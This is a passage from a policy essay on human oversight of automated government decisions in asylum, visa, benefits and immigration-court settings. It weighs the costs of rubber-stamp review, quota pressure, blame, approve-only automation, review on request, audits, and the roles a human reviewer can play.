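Any measure of speed also has to include the time that follows a wrong decision. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. If careful review adds four weeks to every applicant's wait, and each wrong refusal adds 50 weeks for an appeal, review must prevent more than 8 wrong refusals per 100 applicants to reduce total waiting time. Very accurate software wouldn't make that many errors, so the case for reviewing its decisions would have to rest on the harm of a wrong refusal or on the applicant's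 claim to a human decision.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

A wrong refusal first harms the person refused, who may lose income, a home or protection from persecution. Some people appeal, and a tribunal then has to do the work the agency skipped.

To include appeals in the formula, let *r* be the share of decisions that people appeal and *a* the minutes that an appeal takes from everybody involved. The total per case becomes:

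*v + qh + ra*

Rubber-stamping saves 16.4 minutes per case compared with careful checking. If an appeal takes five hours of official time, that saving is gone once rubber-stamping causes about 5.5 extra appeals per 100 decisions. With 8 extra appeals, the appeals take up 24 minutes per case, more than rubber-stamping saves. The agency may not notice this extra work, because the tribunal usually has a separate budget. The number of appeals also understates the number of errors, since many people who wrongly lose a claim never appeal. Robodebt looked cheap for years partly because so many of its victims paid without challenging the debt.

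Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warns that errors from the Home Office's asylum tools could add to court backlogs. It also argues that checking the tools' output increases workloads and that no research shows a productivity gain in this context. The claim about research goes too far, because the Home Office did measure savings, though it relied on self-reported times and didn't follow cases through to appeal.

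The United States tried very fast human review when it streamlined the Board of Immigration Appeals between 1999 and 2002. The board hears appeals of immigration judges' decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* describes a board member who signed more than 50 cases in one day, or nearly one every ten minutes if he worked nine hours without a break. The Department of Justice considered the reform a success. The number of pending cases fell from 56,000 in August 2002 to about 28,000 by January 2006, and the department reported that the federal courts were reversing or returning about the same proportion of decisions as before.

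However, the number of people challenging the board's decisions in the federal courts rose sharply, which moved part of the backlog to judges whose time costs more. If the courts reverse a constant share of these cases, they reverse many more decisions than before, and they still have to read the rest.

In 2026 the government tried to go further with a rule that would have dismissed every appeal against an adverse decision unless most of the board's members voted within ten days to hear it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the board's role would have changed from a gate to a switch, because an appeal would fail if its members did nothing. The government cited an overwhelming backlog, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). The court struck down much of the rule on 8 March, the day before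 it was due to start, because the agency hadn't let the public comment first. Several provisions were still blocked in June, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026). The ruling was about procedure, so it doesn't settle whether the government could bring in the same rule after a proper consultation.

### Why targets favour approval

For an official with a quota, rejecting an output is harder than approving it, because she then has to redo the case. Suppose she works 450 minutes a day. With 25 files, she has 18 minutes for each, which is the time the table gives for careful checking. Her manager then raises the target to 50. If she still rejects one output in ten, redoing those five cases properly takes 300 minutes and leaves her three minutes to check each file.

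With three minutes per case, the reviewer will notice fewer errors, so she will have fewer cases to redo and will meet her target more easily. Her manager sees that staff now reject only 2% of outputs, concludes that the software has improved, and raises the target again. The manager should have taken the low rejection rate as a warning that staff were missing errors. Human review can weaken in this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

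The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff in Britain about AI transcription tools. Sargeant reports that the tools saved time, but that some managers responded by expecting more, including longer and more detailed assessments. When managers raise caseloads after a saving, staff work as intensely as before and have no extra time to check what the tool wrote.

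In 2018, the US government set each immigration judge a goal of 700 completed cases a year. It dropped the individual goals in 2021. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), a memo from the acting director of the agency that runs the courts, sets targets for whole courts instead. Under the memo, courts should complete 95% of cases within 60 days if the person is in detention and within a year otherwise, and should finish 95% of full hearings on the first scheduled date.

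Owen insists that the targets don't limit any judge's independence, and calls the old goal easy to meet, since judges completed an average of 958 cases each in the 2024 financial year. If a judge works 1,600 hours a year, that is about 100 minutes per case, including reading the file and giving the decision. Judges can finish that many cases, but the average doesn't measure how well they decided them. The target for first hearings is more worrying, because a judge who adjourns so that someone can obtain a medical report makes the court's figures worse.

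The one-year target applies only to new and reopened cases. This weakens the American Immigration Lawyers Association's objection that the target is mathematically impossible because the average case had been pending for 636 days in December 2025. But courts that hurry new cases to meet the target may leave people in the old backlog waiting even longer.

### Blame without control

When one of the three-minute files turns out to be wrong, the official's name is on the letter. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

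One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators were in charge of the reactor but had misleading information about it, much like an official who signs a refusal based on a score they can't examine.

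This can be true even though it seems to conflict with the evidence from Kentucky, where judges apparently followed recommendations because doing so protected them from blame. A judge who overrides a tool takes a personal risk in that case, and the consequences may come within days. Blame for following a tool is rare and comes late, usually when a journalist or an inquiry discovers a pattern. Approving the output is therefore still the safer choice in any single case, even for someone who may eventually be blamed for hundreds of approvals.

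An official who had an hour to review a file and never opened it deserves blame for the result. An inquiry can usually distinguish this official from one who had too little time by checking how many files the manager assigned that day.

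## What can supplement or replace review of each case?

An authority whose officials have only three minutes per file can change which files they see, when they see them, or what they do with them. These are alternatives to hiring more officials or letting them sign files they haven't read.

### Automating only approvals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software approve part of a visa application but never refuse one. It began using predictive models on visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the models sort incoming files and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. Eligibility covers questions such as whether visitors can pay for the trip and will leave afterwards. An officer then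 checks for security risks and criminal records and makes the final decision.

Software can approve some other types of application on its own, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Immigration News Canada reports that automation has assessed more than seven million applications since 2017.

This design puts people where an error hurts the applicant most. Someone who gets a visa rarely wants a hearing or an explanation, while an applicant who is refused can at least expect that an officer has considered the case.

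Speeding up only the simple cases has a limited effect on the total time, though. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system makes the eligibility check 87% faster for simple files, such as those of some people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. Suppose that half of all files are simple and take ten minutes, and the other half take thirty. If the software cuts ten minutes to 1.3, the average falls from 20 minutes to about 15.7, which makes processing 1.28 times as fast. Even if simple files took no time at all, processing would be only 1.33 times as fast, because officers spent three-quarters of their time on the difficult files.

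One risk is that software approves cases it should not. IRCC has officers fully review a share of the files its software approves, to check that the system works as intended. In welfare, a wrong approval can also harm the recipient if the agency later demands the money back.

The design also fails when there isn't enough for everyone who applies. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software that ranks households needing humanitarian aid, under the rule that it may queue them for human review but may not reject any. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population. If there is aid for 1,000 households and 5,000 are waiting, the reviewers may never reach the household ranked 3,000th, which is then in effect refused without a human decision. Automating only approvals therefore suits visas and legal entitlements better than social housing or emergency aid.

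### Does a missing approval make an applicant suspect?

IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. In *Is This Not Enough?*, a study of the visa system, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add that officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis of a file.

Officers may still draw conclusions from which files they receive. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes an early pilot that sorted Chinese applications into risk tiers, approved the lowest tier automatically and sent the medium and high tiers to officers. An officer who knows this can infer, just from being asked to assess a file in full, that the applicant was not placed in the lowest-risk tier.

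The guess would be statistically sound. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants should be refused, and the software correctly approves 50 of the other 80. Of the 50 files left for officers, 40% should be refused, compared with 20% of the original 100. No application has become weaker, but an officer who expects more bad files may read an ambiguous bank statement less generously. Mixing in some files that the software would have approved helps only a little. If IRCC added five, the share would still be 36%.

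It isn't clear how much this affects real decisions. IRCC could find out by giving two groups of officers the same files and telling only one group that the software had not approved them.

Applicants cannot find this out for themselves. Das and colleagues read discussions among visa applicants on Reddit, who mostly tried to work out the hidden criteria by comparing their results. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, declared C$1,500, and was refused for insufficient funds. Another, who was pregnant and wanted her parents' support when the baby came, worried that applying for them again and being refused could hurt their future chances. These posts aren't a representative sample and can't establish whether the software influenced any refusal, but they show that a delay can do much the same harm as a refusal, and a rule about refusals doesn't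 prevent harm from delay.

The courts haven't settled the matter either. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five challenges in Canada's Federal Court, all concerning Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows officers a simplified view of an applicant's information and helps them prepare reasons. Chinook is separate from the models that sort visitor visa applications, and IRCC says it contains no AI.

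Applicants who challenged the technology lost. In *Haghshenas*, the court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI has no bearing on whether a decision is reasonable. In *Raja*, the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. Applicants did better when they challenged the officers' reasons. The court set aside the refusal in *Safarian* because its mostly boilerplate reasons were illogical, and in *Khosravi* it criticised an officer for not properly considering a detailed study plan.

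*Mehrara* (2024) followed the same pattern. An Iranian woman with a place on a master's course in Canada won her case because the officer hadn't dealt with her evidence, but the Federal Court found nothing unfair in the use of Chinook. The judge did warn that systematically deleting the material such tools generate may not be best practice. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

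This approach catches bad reasons but would probably miss the effect of sorting on how officers read files. If sorting makes an officer more suspicious of an applicant, the refusal letter will mention the applicant's savings but not the suspicion. An immigration lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* blames generic refusals partly on pressure to work faster. If the lawyer is right, automatic approvals will help the remaining applicants only if officers can spend the time saved on those applicants' files.

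### Human review on request

An authority can also automate refusals and promise that a person will review the case of anyone who objects. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *How AI can learn from the law*, mainly with examples from medicine. Scarce experts would see only the disputed cases, and the person appealing could supply facts that nobody had thought to collect. In an example they take from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg.

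They also suggest varying how far the reviewer defers to the machine, as appeal courts do with lower courts. The reviewer might intervene only for a clear error on questions of pure accuracy, but would consider questions of fairness or morality afresh. For example, a benefits office could defer to the software on the arithmetic of an award but not on whether somebody's hardship is serious.

Reviewing only the refusals that claimants challenge can save officials a great deal of time. Suppose that software refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, and 5% of the others do, officials have 750 cases to review. At half an hour each, that takes 375 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for reviewing every refusal. But even perfect reviewers would correct only 300 of the 1,000 mistakes, because the other 700 wrongly refused claimants would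 not have asked for a review.

It therefore matters a great deal who appeals. Cohen and colleagues recognise that appeals might come only from sophisticated or well-off people, and propose free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders. They also discuss fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. Those ideas might suit a dispute between a hospital and an insurer, but even a small fee would deter many people who have just lost their income. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs. An authority that adopts one should at least review a random sample of the refusals nobody challenged, because a low appeal rate can mean either that people are satisfied or that they have given up.

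Review on request also comes after the decision, when the harm may already have begun. Michigan's MiDAS system started taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who didn't respond to its fraud accusations. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, according to *Humans in the Loop*. EU rules already allow online platforms to remove content automatically, with human review only after a complaint, and Verfassungsblog questions whether such late review can undo the harm.

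One remedy is to suspend the decision until the time for objecting has passed or the review is over. This works well for a demand for repayment or a plan to stop someone's benefit, because the authority only has to wait. It doesn't help a new claimant, who has no payments to continue, unless the authority pays something provisionally. It can't work for an arrest, so a person needs to consider each decision to detain before it is carried out.

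The review must also be genuine and timely. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European law gives no guidance on judging the quality of human review after the event. An official who starts by reading the machine's refusal may simply adopt it. Courts are a further check, but they can be short of time too. Staff at Canada's Federal Court, which hears visa challenges, work at weekends and on holiday to keep up, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026).

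### Overseeing the system

Because people often fail to correct an algorithm's errors in individual cases, Green would have them focus their judgment on whether to use an algorithm at all. An agency that wanted to use one for high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in a written report, and couldn't use it until the public or an elected body had approved the report.

The report would address two questions. The first is whether the algorithm should be used for this kind of decision. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, transparent tests for that task.

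| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

The second question is how people and the algorithm will work together. Green wants agencies to test this before adopting a system, first in quick experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. Green says agencies shouldn't use the system if the combination doesn't improve decisions. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

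Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example for the approval stage. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments there must publish reports on proposed surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. National agencies could publish their plans and answer public comments, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

Green's proposal makes leaders answer for the systems they choose, and allows full automation where the rules are clear and the software is good. But it doesn't give anyone a hearing. If a council approves a benefits system in March and the system rejects a woman's claim in May, she still needs someone to listen to her.

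Canada's experience suggests that the written justification can also become a formality. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa system's impact assessment ask for a longer explanation. The department judged that the system had little to no impact on people's rights, partly because the software only makes positive decisions. The National Research Council, as an outside reviewer, praised the documentation and examined the model but mostly didn't study how officers decide, so Green's second question went largely unanswered.

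The people a system affects may not be part of the public that approves it. Visa applicants, for example, live abroad and can't vote in Canada. Public approval can also go out of date. The National Research Council endorsed retraining the visa models every three months, so a council that approved such models would soon be responsible for a different version.

Johann Laux, who helped develop the distinction between gates and switches, assumes that the overseers will sometimes fail too. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review their decisions rather than simply trusting them. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and applies it to the people who oversee AI. His principles include giving reasons, limited mandates that need renewal, collective decisions, and transparency. A benefits office might rotate its reviewers, have two of them decide the hardest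 cases, and let an outside body inspect their work. This approach usefully adds to Green's proposal, which relies heavily on a single decision at the start. But it takes staff time, and two reviewers who share a manager and a target may well make the same mistakes.

Regular audits take less time than reviewing every case. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% wrong. If auditors spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, they need 200 hours, compared with 20,000 to check every decision. They should find about 20 errors and can estimate the true error rate at roughly 1% to 3%, which is precise enough to detect a system that has gone badly wrong.

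But the other 1,980 or so errors remain, unless the auditors can trace them to a common cause and search all the files for it. Random samples also tend to miss problems that affect small groups. If the software mishandles 100 people with an unusual disability, there is more than a one in three chance that a sample of 1,000 will include none of them. Auditors should take extra cases from groups they have reason to worry about, and examine refusals as well as approvals.

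### Changing the reviewer's task

Where the law or the stakes require a person in every case, an authority can still have that person make a judgment before seeing the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged legal cases from testimonies, with support from an AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who gave their own judgment first were more accurate than those who saw the AI's assessment first.

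Judging first might also reduce the AI's benefit when it is right. The first experiment seemed to show this, but in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample, the difference wasn't statistically significant. That is encouraging, although the participants, unlike many officials, had no backlog to clear. Because judging first saves little time, an office could reserve it for its most serious decisions and a random sample of the others.

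Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only when an official overrides the software, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring written reasons for agreement too could help by removing part of that advantage. But officials can satisfy the rule with stock phrases, as Canada's visa refusals show, and a language model can write more convincing ones. A better rule would require officials to cite evidence from the file that the software's output doesn't mention.

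Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention, but they give only a rough measure of each reviewer's performance. If an official catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. Testing 20 officials with 20 planted errors each gives a much more precise rate for the office as a whole. Managers should therefore use the tests to judge working conditions, not to rank staff.

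Reviewers also need protected time. An authority could run a trial to measure how long careful reviews take, set a maximum caseload based on the results, and forbid managers from raising it merely because staff reject fewer outputs. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors or protected time among officials who review AI decisions, so nobody knows how much they would help.

Green expects such changes to help somewhat but doubts they can solve the problem. He argues that even perfect reviewers couldn't redeem a system with an unjust purpose, and might make the system harder to argue against. He is right, but most benefits systems have a legitimate purpose, and a modest improvement to them is worth having.

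### What is the person there to do?

Choosing between these designs is hard if nobody has decided what the person is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers usually put a human in the loop without deciding this. They blame a habit of assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, as if the two didn't affect each other. But adding a person creates a combined system that can fail in its own ways.

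"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles a person can have in an automated system and recommends that lawmakers state which ones they intend. The role determines what powers the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions must understand the system but doesn't necessarily need the power to overrule it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all, which is a good reason to make agencies describe the role openly.

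Agencies may not describe the reviewer's role honestly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest lighter supervision for agencies that define and defend a role well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that don't. Courts could also test whether reviewers fulfill their stated role. If a statute said that reviewers were there to correct errors, an agency would have to show that they had caught some.

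The roles in this table are theirs, while the matching designs and weaknesses draw on the alternatives above.

| Role | What the person does | Design that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes wrong, unsuitable or biased results | Judgment before seeing the output; audits for shared errors | Saves little time; samples miss rare errors |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | A person on the loop with the power to suspend it | Skills fade when little goes wrong |
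| Justificatory | Gives reasons | Officers decide and explain all refusals | Stock phrases |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person with respect | A hearing before a refusal, or on request where delay does little harm | On request, it reaches only those who ask |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Leaders justify the system publicly; reviewers have real control | Blame can still fall on junior staff |
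| Stand-in | Shows that something has been done | None; lawmakers should choose another role | Protects nobody |
| Friction | Slows the system down | A waiting period before an adverse decision takes effect | Little help to new claimants |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | An openly stated employment rule | May protect staff at claimants' expense |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Staff who help with applications and appeals | No power over the result |

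Some of these roles are easy to confuse in politics. The Social Science Research Council (2026) describes a wave of American bills that require a human in the loop in particular sectors, and notes that unions see such rules as vital protection against job losses. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that people often defend jobs by arguing that humans catch errors. If errors were the only concern, better software might solve the problem.

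One official can't easily fill all nine roles in three minutes. A benefits office could divide them among auditors who look for errors, caseworkers who hear the people the office is about to refuse, and a senior manager who answers for the system. The caseworkers would need the power to change a result when a claimant tells them something new.
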